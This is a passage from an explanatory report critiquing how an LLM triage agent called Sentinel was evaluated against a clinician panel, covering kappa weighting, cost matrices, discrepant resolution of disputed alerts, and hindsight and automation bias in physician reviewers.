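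A common summary is the share of ratings "within one level" of the reference, which is 95.9% for the agent and 88.9% for the fixed rule. This measure accepts one-level errors in either direction, but some investigators accept them only when the rating is too urgent. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI triage tools on about 10,000 emergency department cases and reported this one-sided measure as "acceptable accuracy". For the better tool, it raised accuracy from 57.5% to 86.1%. The same measure gives 88.2% for Sentinel.

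Their results also show that a lenient measure can make undertriage look rare. The better tool rated 67.1% of patients at the most urgent of the five levels too low, but almost always by one level, so a "within one level" score for this group would be about 98%. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage in Nigerian primary care, has a similar problem. Its "lenient sensitivity" counts a high-urgency case as caught unless the model puts it at the lowest level. By that definition, Sentinel and the fixed rule both score 100% on emergencies.

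Investigators can avoid the problem by reporting results at several cut-offs. *ELICITED* (2026), another test of AI triage, gives the share of cases that each model rated at least one level too low, at least two levels too low and so on. The models ranked differently at different cut-offs, so the model that rated the most cases too low didn't always make the most severe errors.

### Weighted kappa and what it hides

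Weighted kappa condenses the whole table into one number. In the quadratic version, each error costs the square of its gap, so being one level out costs 1, two levels 4 and three levels 9. The formula compares the total with what chance would produce:

quadratic-weighted kappa = 1 − (observed cost ÷ cost expected by chance)

The agent was off by one level 124 times, two levels 17 times and three levels twice. Its observed penalty is 124 × 1 + 17 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 210.

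The expected penalty is the total we would get if the agent's ratings were shuffled at random across the readings. The agent called 56 of the 467 readings an emergency, and the panel called 242 "not an issue", so about 56 × 242 ÷ 467 = 29 readings would get both ratings by chance. Each would carry a penalty of 9, for a total of 261. Adding up all the combinations of ratings gives about 945. Kappa is then 1 − 210 ÷ 945 = 0.778, the figure that Kim and colleagues report. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The fixed rule scores 0.573 and the adaptive rule 0.235.

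Weighted kappa squares the gap between two ratings, so it treats overtriage and undertriage alike. If the two sets of ratings were swapped, with the agent's as the reference standard and the panel's as the output of a new system, kappa would still be 0.778. But the new system would rate 105 readings too low and only 38 too high, and it would catch 23 of 56 emergencies. Few services would want it, even though it has the same kappa as Sentinel.

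Squaring the gaps also makes small errors look negligible. *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital* (2014) reported agreement for nurses' ratings of written scenarios as 0.72 with unweighted kappa, 0.84 when the penalty rose in proportion to the gap, and 0.92 when it rose with the square of the gap. Yet the nurses misrated 37.8% of the scenarios at the second most urgent level, and 99.2% of those errors were undertriage. The agent's kappa rises in the same way, from 0.53 unweighted to 0.67 and then 0.78, so a kappa means little without its weighting.

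Researchers disagree about whether quadratic weighted kappa suits triage. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* defends it on the grounds that rating a red patient yellow is less serious than rating the same patient green. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that weighted kappa underweights one-level disagreements and so overstates the reliability of a triage scale. Both points are reasonable, but quadratic weighting has a deeper problem. It penalizes rating a red patient yellow as much as rating a yellow patient red, although people who run triage services don't consider those errors equally bad.

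### Cost matrices

A cost matrix fixes this by assigning a separate penalty to each combination of system rating and reference rating. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* partly did this by using a version of kappa that penalises disagreements most at the most urgent levels.

The choice of penalties can determine which system ranks higher. The example below uses invented penalties. One level of overtriage always adds 1 point, and lower totals are better.

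| Cost of undertriage | Agent | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per level | 164 | 269 |
| 30 per level | 1,324 | 1,255 |
| 30 per level, but 1 for "monitor" rated "not an issue" | 599 | 1,023 |
| As in the row above, but also 1 for an emergency rated "urgent" | 570 | 327 |

If a level of undertriage counts the same as a level of overtriage, the agent does much better than the fixed rule. If it counts more than about 18 times as much, the fixed rule does better, because the rule's errors add up to 34 levels of undertriage and the agent's add up to 40. But 25 of the agent's 40 levels come from "monitor" readings that it rated "not an issue", where the harm is a missed review some time in the next two weeks. If those errors are given little weight, the agent does better again.

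The order reverses again in the last row, entirely because of the 24 emergencies that the fixed rule called urgent. If nurses phone every urgent patient within the hour, the wrong label does little harm and the fixed rule is better, but if they take until the next morning, it could be disastrous. With the other errors weighted as in that row, the agent is better if rating an emergency "urgent" is worse than rating about 12 readings one level too high. A panel of clinicians rating readings can't determine how much worse it is, because that depends on how quickly the service responds to each label.

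Some scoring formulas weight errors differently in ways that are hard to see. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes software that improves triage programs automatically by maximising 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × the share of emergencies caught. The second term was included because undertriage is riskier, but the extra penalty it gives a missed emergency depends on how common emergencies are. In a sample like Sentinel's, where 5% of readings were emergencies, missing one would lower the score about 4.4 times as much as any other error. If 20% were emergencies, it would lower the score less than twice as much. The formula also gives the same penalty for sending an urgent patient home as for seeing a well patient too soon.

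### Is a one-level gap acceptable?

Kim and colleagues had physicians re-review the 17 readings that the agent rated two or more levels too high. They left out the 88 that were one level too high, arguing that these fall within the range of normal disagreement between clinicians.

If the agent rates a single reading "urgent" and two of three clinicians rate it "monitor", another competent clinician might well have chosen "urgent", so nobody can be confident that the agent was wrong.

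The 88 may still not be acceptable together. Clinicians ordinarily disagree in both directions. In the leave-one-out results, five of the six clinicians together had 96 ratings above their colleagues' and 95 below. The sixth, the nurse practitioner who overrated a third of readings, had 50 above and 12 below. The agent had 169 above and 50 below. When several balanced clinicians share the work, much of their disagreement cancels out over a week, but a system that tends to rate high does so on every shift.

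Part of the agent's lean toward high ratings could be an artefact, because more than half of the readings were "not an issue" and couldn't be rated any lower. But the five balanced clinicians faced the same limit, and the lean remains among the readings that the panel rated "urgent" or "monitor", where errors can go in either direction. The agent rated 66 of those too high and 37 too low.

Suppose a system rated every reading one level above the panel, except the emergencies, which can't go higher. It would match the panel on 24 of 467 readings, and it would send 104 patients for contact within the hour when the panel had chosen 24. Yet all of its ratings would be within one level of the panel's, so each could pass as normal disagreement, and its quadratic-weighted kappa would be 0.60, higher than the fixed rule's.

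In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 112 written psychiatric cases with four urgency levels. The chatbots made 786 errors, of which 763 were too urgent and about 95% were off by only one level. Clinicians rating the same cases agreed with each other 63.1% of the time, so nearly all of the errors could be excused individually as normal disagreement. Judging them individually would miss the main finding that every chatbot leaned towards too much urgency.

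A tendency to escalate one level above the panel also creates work. Of the agent's 88 one-level escalations, 23 moved a patient from contact within a day to contact within the hour, 35 moved a patient from a review within two weeks to contact within a day, and 30 added a review that the panel thought unnecessary. The second group accounts for 35 of the agent's 52 false actionable alerts, so dismissing one-level gaps as normal disagreement would leave out most of the false alarms that staff would have to answer.

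The agent's higher ratings might still be right. The clinicians worked fast from summaries, and if they tended to underrate these patients, the agent was correcting them. The panel's ratings can't be used to check this, because they are the standard the agent is being measured against. Physicians could have tested it by re-reviewing a random sample of the 88, mixed with readings on which the agent and the panel agreed, without knowing which were which.

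## Expert re-review of disputed escalations

In adjudication, additional experts review a disputed case and choose between the panel's rating and the alerting system's. Kim and colleagues had two physicians do this for 17 of the 105 readings that Sentinel rated higher than the panel did. After discussion, the physicians classed none of the 17 as true overtriage. This result is the main support for the claim that Sentinel's extra escalations are clinically defensible.

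### What the two physicians decided

The 17 readings were those the agent rated two or three levels above the majority. The published tables imply that the panel rated 8 of them "monitor" and the agent called all 8 emergencies. The panel rated the other 9 "not an issue", and the agent called 7 urgent and 2 emergencies. All 17 are therefore among the agent's 52 false actionable alerts. Kim and colleagues prioritized them because a wrong escalation would matter most in these cases.

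The physicians worked separately and re-graded each reading on the same four levels. They had much the same patient information as the panel, and they could also see the original clinicians' ratings and the agent's full reasoning, with the records it cited. Kim and colleagues then put each new grade into one of three categories:

- Justified: the physician chose the agent's level or a higher one.
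- Debatable: the physician chose a level above the panel's majority but below the agent's.
- True overtriage: the physician agreed with the panel's majority.

| | First physician | Second physician | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Debatable | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| True overtriage | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One of the 17 was a weight of 72.05 kg, which the panel called "not an issue". The patient was an 87-year-old woman with swollen legs and breathlessness when lying flat, who was taking diuretics and had left hospital the day before. Her usual weight was between 66.75 and 68.8 kg. That day, her oxygen level was 90%, below her normal range, and her blood pressure was higher than it had been recently. The agent inferred that she was retaining fluid and rated the reading urgent. The first physician agreed, and the second rated it an emergency.

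This alert does not look like a false alarm. The agent calculated a weight gain of 11.6 to 13.1 pounds by measuring from the bottom of the patient's usual range, but even measured from the top, she had gained about 7 pounds (3.2 kg) in roughly two days. The fixed rule alerts on a gain of more than 2 kg in two days, so it should have flagged her too. The case is therefore better evidence that the panel made a mistake than that the agent has an unusual skill.

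The case also shows that an escalation can count as "justified" even when the agent undertriaged the patient by the second physician's standard. That physician wanted someone to contact her within the hour, and the agent had allowed a day.

In the other published example, both physicians rated the 82-year-old woman with the reading of 172/117 an emergency, mainly because of the pressure itself. The paper states the tie-breaking rule that the agent cited in two ways. In one, an "uncertain but possible" risk is enough for an emergency, and in the other the risk must be "not just possible but probable". The wording matters a good deal because almost any frail patient with an odd reading meets the first standard.

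### Testing the figure of 100%

Kim and colleagues report a "100% non-overtriage" rate by counting the debatable cases together with the justified ones. But in the 6 debatable cases, the physicians read the agent's argument and still rated the patient lower than the agent did. If the physicians' joint verdict is the new reference standard, 6 of the 17 cases (35%) are still overtriage. The count is 10 of 17 if only the first physician's ratings are used.

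Whether a debatable case was a needless call depends on the levels the panel and the agent chose. If the panel chose "monitor" and the agent chose "emergency", a debatable verdict means "urgent", so the patient did need a call, though not within the hour. If the panel chose "not an issue" and the agent chose "urgent", it can only mean "monitor". The physicians then thought the patient's record deserved a review within two weeks, but agreed with the panel that nobody had to phone her that day. Kim and colleagues don't give the levels for the 6 debatable cases, so anywhere from none to all of them may have been needless calls.

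A verdict of true overtriage, by contrast, was hard to reach, because the physician had to choose exactly the same level as the panel. For the 9 readings that the panel called "not an issue", the physician had to decide that no response was needed, which neither physician ever did. The errors the physicians found separately must therefore be among the 8 readings that the panel rated "monitor" and the agent rated emergencies. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the agent penalising normal current readings, such as 121/75, because the patient's pressure had swung widely in the past. Their proposal to tune out this behaviour is sensible, but odd given a final count of zero errors.

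According to the abstract, the physicians also validated the agent in 88–94% of cases, a range that reflects their separate scores of 15 and 16 out of 17. Before they talked, both must have upheld the same 14 or 15 alerts, and they put at least 4 of the 17 in different categories. Together they judged fewer alerts to be true overtriage than either had alone, which is a reason to give more weight to the separate ratings.

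The sample of 17 alerts is also small. If the true error rate among such alerts is r, the chance of finding no errors in 17 is (1 − r)^17, which falls to 2.5% when r is about 20%. Finding no errors in 17 is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an error rate of up to about 20%. The separate counts of 1 and 2 errors are compatible with rates of up to 29% and 36%.

Most of the agent's ratings had no such review. Only 17 of the 105 overtriage cases went to adjudication, according to the methods section, although the abstract says "all" of them did. The 38 undertriaged readings and the 324 on which the agent and the panel agreed were not adjudicated either. If we accept every verdict on the 17, the share of the agent's actionable alerts that were correct rises from 64% to 72% (103 of 144) when only the justified cases are counted as correct, and to 76% when all the debatable ones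 are too. The remaining 35 alerts, about a quarter of the total, are one-level escalations from "monitor" to "urgent" that no physician looked at again.

### Did the panel miss something?

The best evidence for the agent is that neither physician rated any of the 17 readings "not an issue", although the panel's majority had given 9 of them that rating. Kim and colleagues conclude that the majority systematically underestimated these readings. Ordinary disagreement between clinicians is too small to explain the result. In the leave-one-out comparison, a clinician rated a reading higher than two agreeing colleagues did 16% of the time. At that rate, each physician would have rated about 3 of the 17 higher than the majority had, but one rated 15 higher and the other 16.

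The agent was also less isolated than its gaps from the majority suggest. It rated the patient two or more levels above all three original clinicians in only 6 of the 17 severe cases. In the other 11, one clinician had rated the patient above the majority but was outvoted.

Part of the shift could still come from how the study presented the cases. The physicians read a detailed argument for escalating, produced by the system under test, but no matching argument for not escalating. They could also see the original ratings, so they could tell that each case was a severe disagreement. Kim and colleagues call the two physicians independent but don't name them, and they list no clinician reviewers as contributors beyond the six on the panel.

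Choosing the cases with the widest gaps for re-review also favours the agent. Clinicians who rate readings quickly sometimes make mistakes, and mistakenly rating a sick patient "not an issue" produces a gap of two levels. A second look at such cases should often lead to a higher rating. The 17 cases are therefore a poor guide to the 88 milder escalations, which are less likely to be explained by panel mistakes and more likely to be explained by the agent's general lean towards urgency.

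For the full set of 105, Kim and colleagues used two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to describe what had prompted each escalation. The first is the model that Sentinel itself runs on. The models sorted the cases into recurring patterns and gave no verdicts:

| Reason for the escalation | Readings |
|---|---|
| Large swings in blood pressure, even if the current value was harmless | 25 |
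| A trend that had worsened over several days | 20 |
| Low oxygen in a patient already on supplemental oxygen | 15 |
| No clinical contact for weeks in a complex patient | about 15 |
| Recent discharge from hospital | 12 |

These add up to about 87, which leaves about 18 readings that fit no pattern. Kim and colleagues take the list as a sign that the agent was exercising judgement and not just reacting to thresholds. But the escalations on it could equally be errors. The largest group closely matches the fault that they attribute to the confirmed errors. The group without recent contact is also questionable, because the agent was instructed not to escalate on that ground alone. Only a physician's review could show how many of these escalations had a better reason.

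### Discrepant resolution

Discrepant resolution, also called discrepant analysis, is the practice in laboratory medicine of re-reviewing only the cases where a new test and its reference standard disagree, then correcting the results. It became common when laboratories compared new DNA-based tests for chlamydia and similar infections with older methods such as culture, which miss some infections. When the new test correctly found an infection that the older method had missed, the comparison counted the result as a false positive. Laboratories therefore ran a third test on the disputed samples and changed the reference result wherever the third test contradicted it.

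These corrections can only help the new test. They can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse, because nobody checks the agreements. If both methods miss the same infection, the mistake stays in the table as a correct negative.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A system and a panel each rate 1,000 home readings, of which 100 need prompt contact. The system catches 60 of the 100 and raises 90 false alarms. The panel also makes mistakes, including some of the same ones as the system.

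| Who called for prompt contact | Readings that needed it | Readings that did not |
|---|---|---|
| System and panel | 50 | 10 |
| System only | 10 | 80 |
| Panel only | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 25 | 795 |

Suppose that physicians who never err re-review the 120 disagreements. They uphold 10 of the system's 90 extra alerts and find that 15 of its 30 apparent misses needed no call. In the corrected table, 85 readings needed contact (the 60 agreed alerts, the 10 upheld alerts and the 15 remaining misses), and the system alerted on 70 of them.

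| | Scored against the panel | After flawless re-review of disagreements | After a coin flip for each disagreement | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed contacts that got an alert | 67% | 82% | 88% | 60% |
| Alerts that were correct | 40% | 47% | 70% | 40% |

The physicians made no mistakes, but their corrections moved both figures further from the true values because the re-review left out the 25 patients whom both the system and the panel missed and the 10 false alarms that both endorsed. Deciding the disputed cases by coin flip would favor the system even more than the physicians' decisions did, because it would uphold half of the extra alerts regardless of their merit.

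The coin example comes from FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US device regulator's advice to companies that want approval for a test. The FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference and tells companies not to calculate accuracy from a table revised this way. It says companies that retest the disputed samples should report those results separately and leave the original table unchanged.

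The guidance is not binding, and it covers tests with two possible results, so it applies to four-level triage only by analogy. Kim and colleagues followed it on one important point by keeping their original accuracy figures and reporting the adjudication in a separate table. But their reasoning is open to the same objection. They argue that measured overtriage probably overstates the agent's true errors because the panel was sometimes wrong. If the panel underrated patients whom the agent flagged, it may also have underrated patients whom the agent did not flag. The agent and the panel both rated 203 readings "not an issue". If even 5% of those deserved a higher level, the agent undertriaged about 10 readings in addition to the 38 already counted.

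### Positive percent agreement

The FDA also objects to the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" when the comparison method is not a true reference standard. It recommends calling the same calculations positive and negative percent agreement. Positive percent agreement is the share of cases positive by the comparison method that are also positive by the new test, and negative percent agreement is the equivalent for negatives. If the panel's vote does not qualify as a reference standard, Sentinel's 88.5% sensitivity for actionable readings is a positive percent agreement, and its 85.7% specificity is a negative percent agreement.

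Two methods can agree and both be wrong, as the change of name indicates. The direction of the calculation also matters, because the panel judged only 63.9% of the agent's alerts actionable.

Agreement also shifts with the mix of patients. In an example in the guidance, a new test has a positive percent agreement of 90.9% with the comparison method. Quadrupling the number of healthy people in the study lowers the agreement to 76.8% for the same two tests, because a larger share of the comparison method's positives are then false positives.

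### The practice in published studies

Researchers have continued to use discrepant resolution despite the FDA's advice against it. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, resolving the disputed samples raised the positive predictive value of a laboratory's own DNA test from 71.0% to 84.3% and its specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%.

Re-reviewing disputed results can raise a new test's reported accuracy even when most of them are decided against it. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* describes 11 urine samples on which the new test and an established one disagreed. DNA sequencing supported the new test's result on only 3 of them. The paper reports a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 98.3% "after discrepant resolution". *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification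 tests (NAATs)*, a systematic review, cautions that this practice may make the accuracy figures in recent studies too high.

Medical AI research also uses this practice. *RadOnc-GPT* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads cancer patients' records and labels outcomes such as recurrence. The agent disagreed with the existing labels on 48 of 395 cases. Experts reviewed all 48 and found 30 errors in the labels, 13 errors by the agent and 5 cases they could not settle. Correcting the labels raised the agent's measured precision (its positive predictive value) from 74.3% to 90.3% and its accuracy from 87.8% to 95.4%. For bone damage after radiotherapy, precision rose from 48.4% to 81.4%.

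Finding 30 wrong labels among the 48 disputed cases is useful, and it shows that the agent was right more often than the labels where the two differed. But with that many errors in the disputed labels, some of the 347 undisputed labels are probably wrong too, and the revised accuracy counts the agent as correct in all 347 cases.

### The defence of re-reviewing disagreements

Defenders of re-review can reply that leaving the reference standard's errors in place also biases the results, usually against the new test, so a system that is better than its panel can look worse than it is. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test with a true sensitivity of 98% whose sensitivity appears to be 67.1% because of mistakes in the reference method.

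In the late 1990s, statisticians and laboratory scientists argued over whether discrepant resolution, though flawed, was better than the alternative. The debate included Hadgu's 1997 paper on bias in evaluations of DNA-based chlamydia tests and a 1998 paper by Green, Black and Johnson. In *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, Lipman and Astles (1998) found that the bias usually overstates a test's performance. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the revised figures are always higher than the originals, but that either set may be closer to the truth.

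Two worked examples from this literature support them. In the FDA's example, 220 people take a new test and an imperfect older one, and both tests miss the same 6 patients. The new test's sensitivity appears to be 91% against the older test and 98% after a perfect third test settles the disagreements. Its true sensitivity is 86%, so the re-review made the estimate worse. In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, the sensitivity appears to be 90% but is really 95.6%. Settling only the disagreements would give about 98.6%, which is too high but closer. The examples differ mainly in how often both tests miss the same patient, which can't be measured by re-reviewing only the disagreements.

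In Sentinel, the agent and the panel could plausibly have missed the same cases. They used much the same records and neither could examine the patient, so both would have missed a stroke that left the vital signs normal.

The re-review is easier to defend as an answer to a narrower question. Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent's most extreme escalations were defensible, and re-reviewing them is a direct way to find out. If defensible means that some competent clinician would have escalated as far as the agent did, 11 of the 17 were defensible by the joint verdict. This standard doesn't measure accuracy. It is harder to justify using the result to support a claim about the agent's overtriage in general or its safety.

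### Checking the agreements too

The repair dates from the same period. At an FDA meeting in February 1998, Meier suggested running the third test on a random sample of the agreements as well as on all the disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues then worked out the statistics. The investigators divide the cases into four groups, according to which of the two methods was positive, and retest a random sample from each. The share of truly positive cases in a group's sample, multiplied by the size of the group, gives an estimate for the whole group:

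estimated true positives in a group = cases in the group × share of its sample that the third test finds positive

Adding up the groups gives the new test's sensitivity and specificity. In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, 800 retests give the precision that would otherwise take about 1,450.

Triage needs larger samples than that example suggests, because few of the readings that everyone dismisses are dangerous. In the invented example above, neither the system nor the panel called for contact on 820 readings, and 25 of those patients needed it. A random sample of 200 would turn up about 6. Scaling that up gives the correct figure of 25 missed patients and a sensitivity of 60% for the system. But with only 6 cases, the number missed could be anywhere from about 9 to 53, and the sensitivity from 47% to 71%. That range still excludes the 82% that came from re-reviewing the disagreements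 alone.

For Sentinel, physicians could have re-reviewed the 17 severe escalations, 40 of the 88 milder ones, all 38 undertriaged readings and 60 of the 324 agreements. At ten minutes a reading, these 155 readings would take each physician about 26 hours. The undertriaged readings matter as much as the rest, because physicians should be as able to confirm the agent's misses as to clear it of false alarms.

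The physicians should also not know which group a reading comes from. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) shows one way to do this, using test questions in which an AI model calculates a medical score from a patient's details. Where the original answer and a newly computed one differed most, a physician received only the patient's details and the question, and in most cases worked out the score without seeing either answer. The masking was good, but the physicians still saw only disputed questions.

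Masking is harder in triage because the agent's reasoning may contain a fact that the panel overlooked, such as a sudden drop in pulse. Physicians who never see that reasoning may overlook the fact too. One solution is for the physician to rate the patient from the full record, then read the agent's reasoning and revise the rating if needed. The investigators publish both ratings. If the first rating matches the agent's, the record alone supports the escalation. If only the second matches, someone can check whether a specific fact changed the physician's mind.

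These repairs would not make the physicians a true reference standard. The FDA accepts the sampling method only when the third test is a true reference standard, and no such test exists for urgency. A repaired study could measure the agent's agreement with careful physicians who have read the whole record. Those physicians would still be a better standard than a panel whose members typically spent less than half a minute on a reading.

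### Reviewing alerts whether or not anyone disputes them

Another approach is to skip the comparison and ask clinicians about the alerts themselves. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, did this for a system that looks for unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. It learned from the records of 2,878 patients when clinicians normally order each laboratory test and drug. It then estimated, for new patients, how probable each actual decision was:

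anomaly score = 1 − probability of the decision, given the patient's condition

The system calculated the score for the day of the decision and again for the next day, and used the lower one as the alert score. A decision therefore had to look unusual on both days to score highly. Typical alerts concerned a test nobody had ordered or a drug nobody had stopped.

Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, judged 222 alerts. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought so, and 121 (55%) met that standard. A majority would have acted on 114 (51%). Rates were highest for alerts about missing laboratory tests (66%) and lowest for alerts about missing drugs (40%). Pairs of physicians in the same group agreed on usefulness 59% to 80% of the time.

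This 55% is not comparable with Sentinel's 100%. Hauskrecht and colleagues drew their cases from the system's alerts in general, while Kim and colleagues drew theirs from alerts that a panel had already rejected and counted partial support as success. The closest equivalent for Sentinel is the 64% of its actionable alerts that a majority of the panel endorsed. Even that comparison is loose, because the panel rated the readings without knowing that an alert existed.

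Hauskrecht and colleagues picked the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates, favouring high scores and patients with several alerts, so the sample was not random either. Only 25% of the lowest-scoring alerts were useful, compared with 66% of the highest-scoring. The share of useful alerts among all 4,870 would therefore probably be below 55%.

Their design did at least let the physicians disagree with the system, and they did so for 101 of the 222 alerts. In one case the system advised continuing heparin, a drug that prevents clots, for a patient two days after heart surgery. The patient was returning to the operating theatre because of persistent bleeding, but this was recorded only in the written progress notes, which the physicians read and the system did not. The physicians could not find the opposite mistake, a dangerous decision that raised no alert, because the investigators gave them only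 alerts to judge.

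## How reviewers reach a verdict, and what sways them

The two physicians who re-reviewed Sentinel's 17 most extreme escalations read the agent's reasoning and discussed the cases, then upheld all 17 at least in part. Reading the reasoning, discussing the case and knowing what happened to the patient can each change a verdict without making it more accurate. Kim and colleagues report no patient outcomes, but staff who review alerts in a working service usually know how the patient fared.

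### Knowing the outcome

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They split the versions at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary. Ratings differed significantly between the two versions in 15 of the 21 pairs.

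If a study tells every reviewer one of two outcomes, it can't show which group's ratings are closer to those of reviewers who don't know the outcome. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) also included a group who read no outcome. In the study, 191 Dutch physicians, mostly from emergency departments, judged four written cases. The table shows the share who called the care adequate in each of three cases.

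| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. In the other cases, the physicians mostly judged decent care more harshly when the outcome was bad, and were somewhat more lenient about poor care when it was good. They also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. For the abdominal pain, the average estimate was 15% among those who read no outcome and 32% among those who read that the patient had done badly. This matters for triage because the alert threshold depends on the probability of danger when the alert went off, and a reviewer who knows about the stroke will tend to overestimate that probability.

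Reflection doesn't seem to stop reviewers from being swayed by a known outcome. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors marked trainee doctors' reasoning out of 10, where 6 is a pass. Identical reasoning scored 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The supervisors then wrote feedback and marked the trainees again, but the scores did not change significantly. About 97% of their comments concerned the reasoning rather than the outcome, so a reviewer's stated reasons may not reveal that the outcome influenced the verdict.

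Expertise may make reviewers somewhat less swayed by a bad outcome. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, asked 212 people to judge three fictional safety incidents. Respondents held staff more responsible when the patient died, though this tendency was weaker among those with expertise in patient safety.

None of these experiments tested an escalation. For escalations, the effect is probably reversed, so that an alert looks justified if the patient had a stroke and excessive if the patient was comfortable. Since most alerts concern patients who turn out to be fine, a service that reviews its alerts after the follow-up call will probably judge too many of them unjustified. A service that reviews only its serious incidents will tend to find undertriage, because every case involves a harmed patient. Both services could avoid most of the problem by giving reviewers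 the record as it stood at the time of the alert.

### Reading the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Choosing senior reviewers for an AI's escalations is therefore sensible, but it isn't enough to prevent automation bias.

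Training has limits too. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six fictional cases, but for one of the two groups, the investigators planted serious errors in its suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted it, and the group exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

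An explanation meant to help a reviewer catch mistakes can also make a mistake more convincing. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations did not remove the harm. The experiment closest to a review of Sentinel's alerts is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 46 physicians answered skin-disease questions, saw an AI's answer and its cited sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then revise their own answers.

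The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the AI in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported it did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and apparent support wasn't randomly assigned, so the questions with plausible citations may have been harder. Still, Sentinel's reasoning also came with cited records. A record can be genuine and still leave open whether a patient needed a call within the hour, as did the record of respiratory failure for the woman with the reading of 172/117.

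Some movement towards the machine is reasonable. Researchers on advice-taking measure it like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a reviewer gives to advice runs from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). When the advice is independent and about as good as the reviewer's own estimate, a weight near one half is often best. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own first ones did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, an expert gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one.

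In 15 of the 17 cases in the Sentinel re-review, the agent had rated the patient exactly two levels above the panel. A physician who privately agreed with the panel but gave the agent's view a weight of one half would have rated the patient one level above the panel, which Kim and colleagues counted as "debatable" and included in the 100%. The physicians recorded no rating before they read the agent's reasoning, so nobody can tell how often this happened.

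When a reviewer has read the system's argument for an escalation, a rejection is better evidence than an approval. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians a series of AI recommendations, about half of them deliberately wrong. The participants accepted 83.5% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, although they said they trusted the wrong ones less. If a reviewer behaves like this and half of a system's disputed escalations are sound, an approval raises the probability that a given escalation is sound from 50% to only 63%, while a rejection lowers it to 25%. The study used fictional cases and an online panel whose credentials nobody checked, so the percentages may not carry over to physicians reviewing real records.

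These findings don't justify hiding the AI's reasoning from physicians who are treating patients, since Chanda's physicians did better with it. But when the AI is being tested, a reviewer who has absorbed its argument tends to repeat its errors, and those errors then count as confirmation. Rating the case first doesn't prevent this. The physicians and pathologists in these two experiments all gave their own answers first, and many still dropped a correct one. Rating first does let investigators measure how much the AI sways reviewers, and it need not reduce accuracy. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

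### Procedures for reaching one verdict

In open discussion, reviewers talk until they settle on a joint answer. There is usually no rule about who speaks first or what happens if they can't agree.

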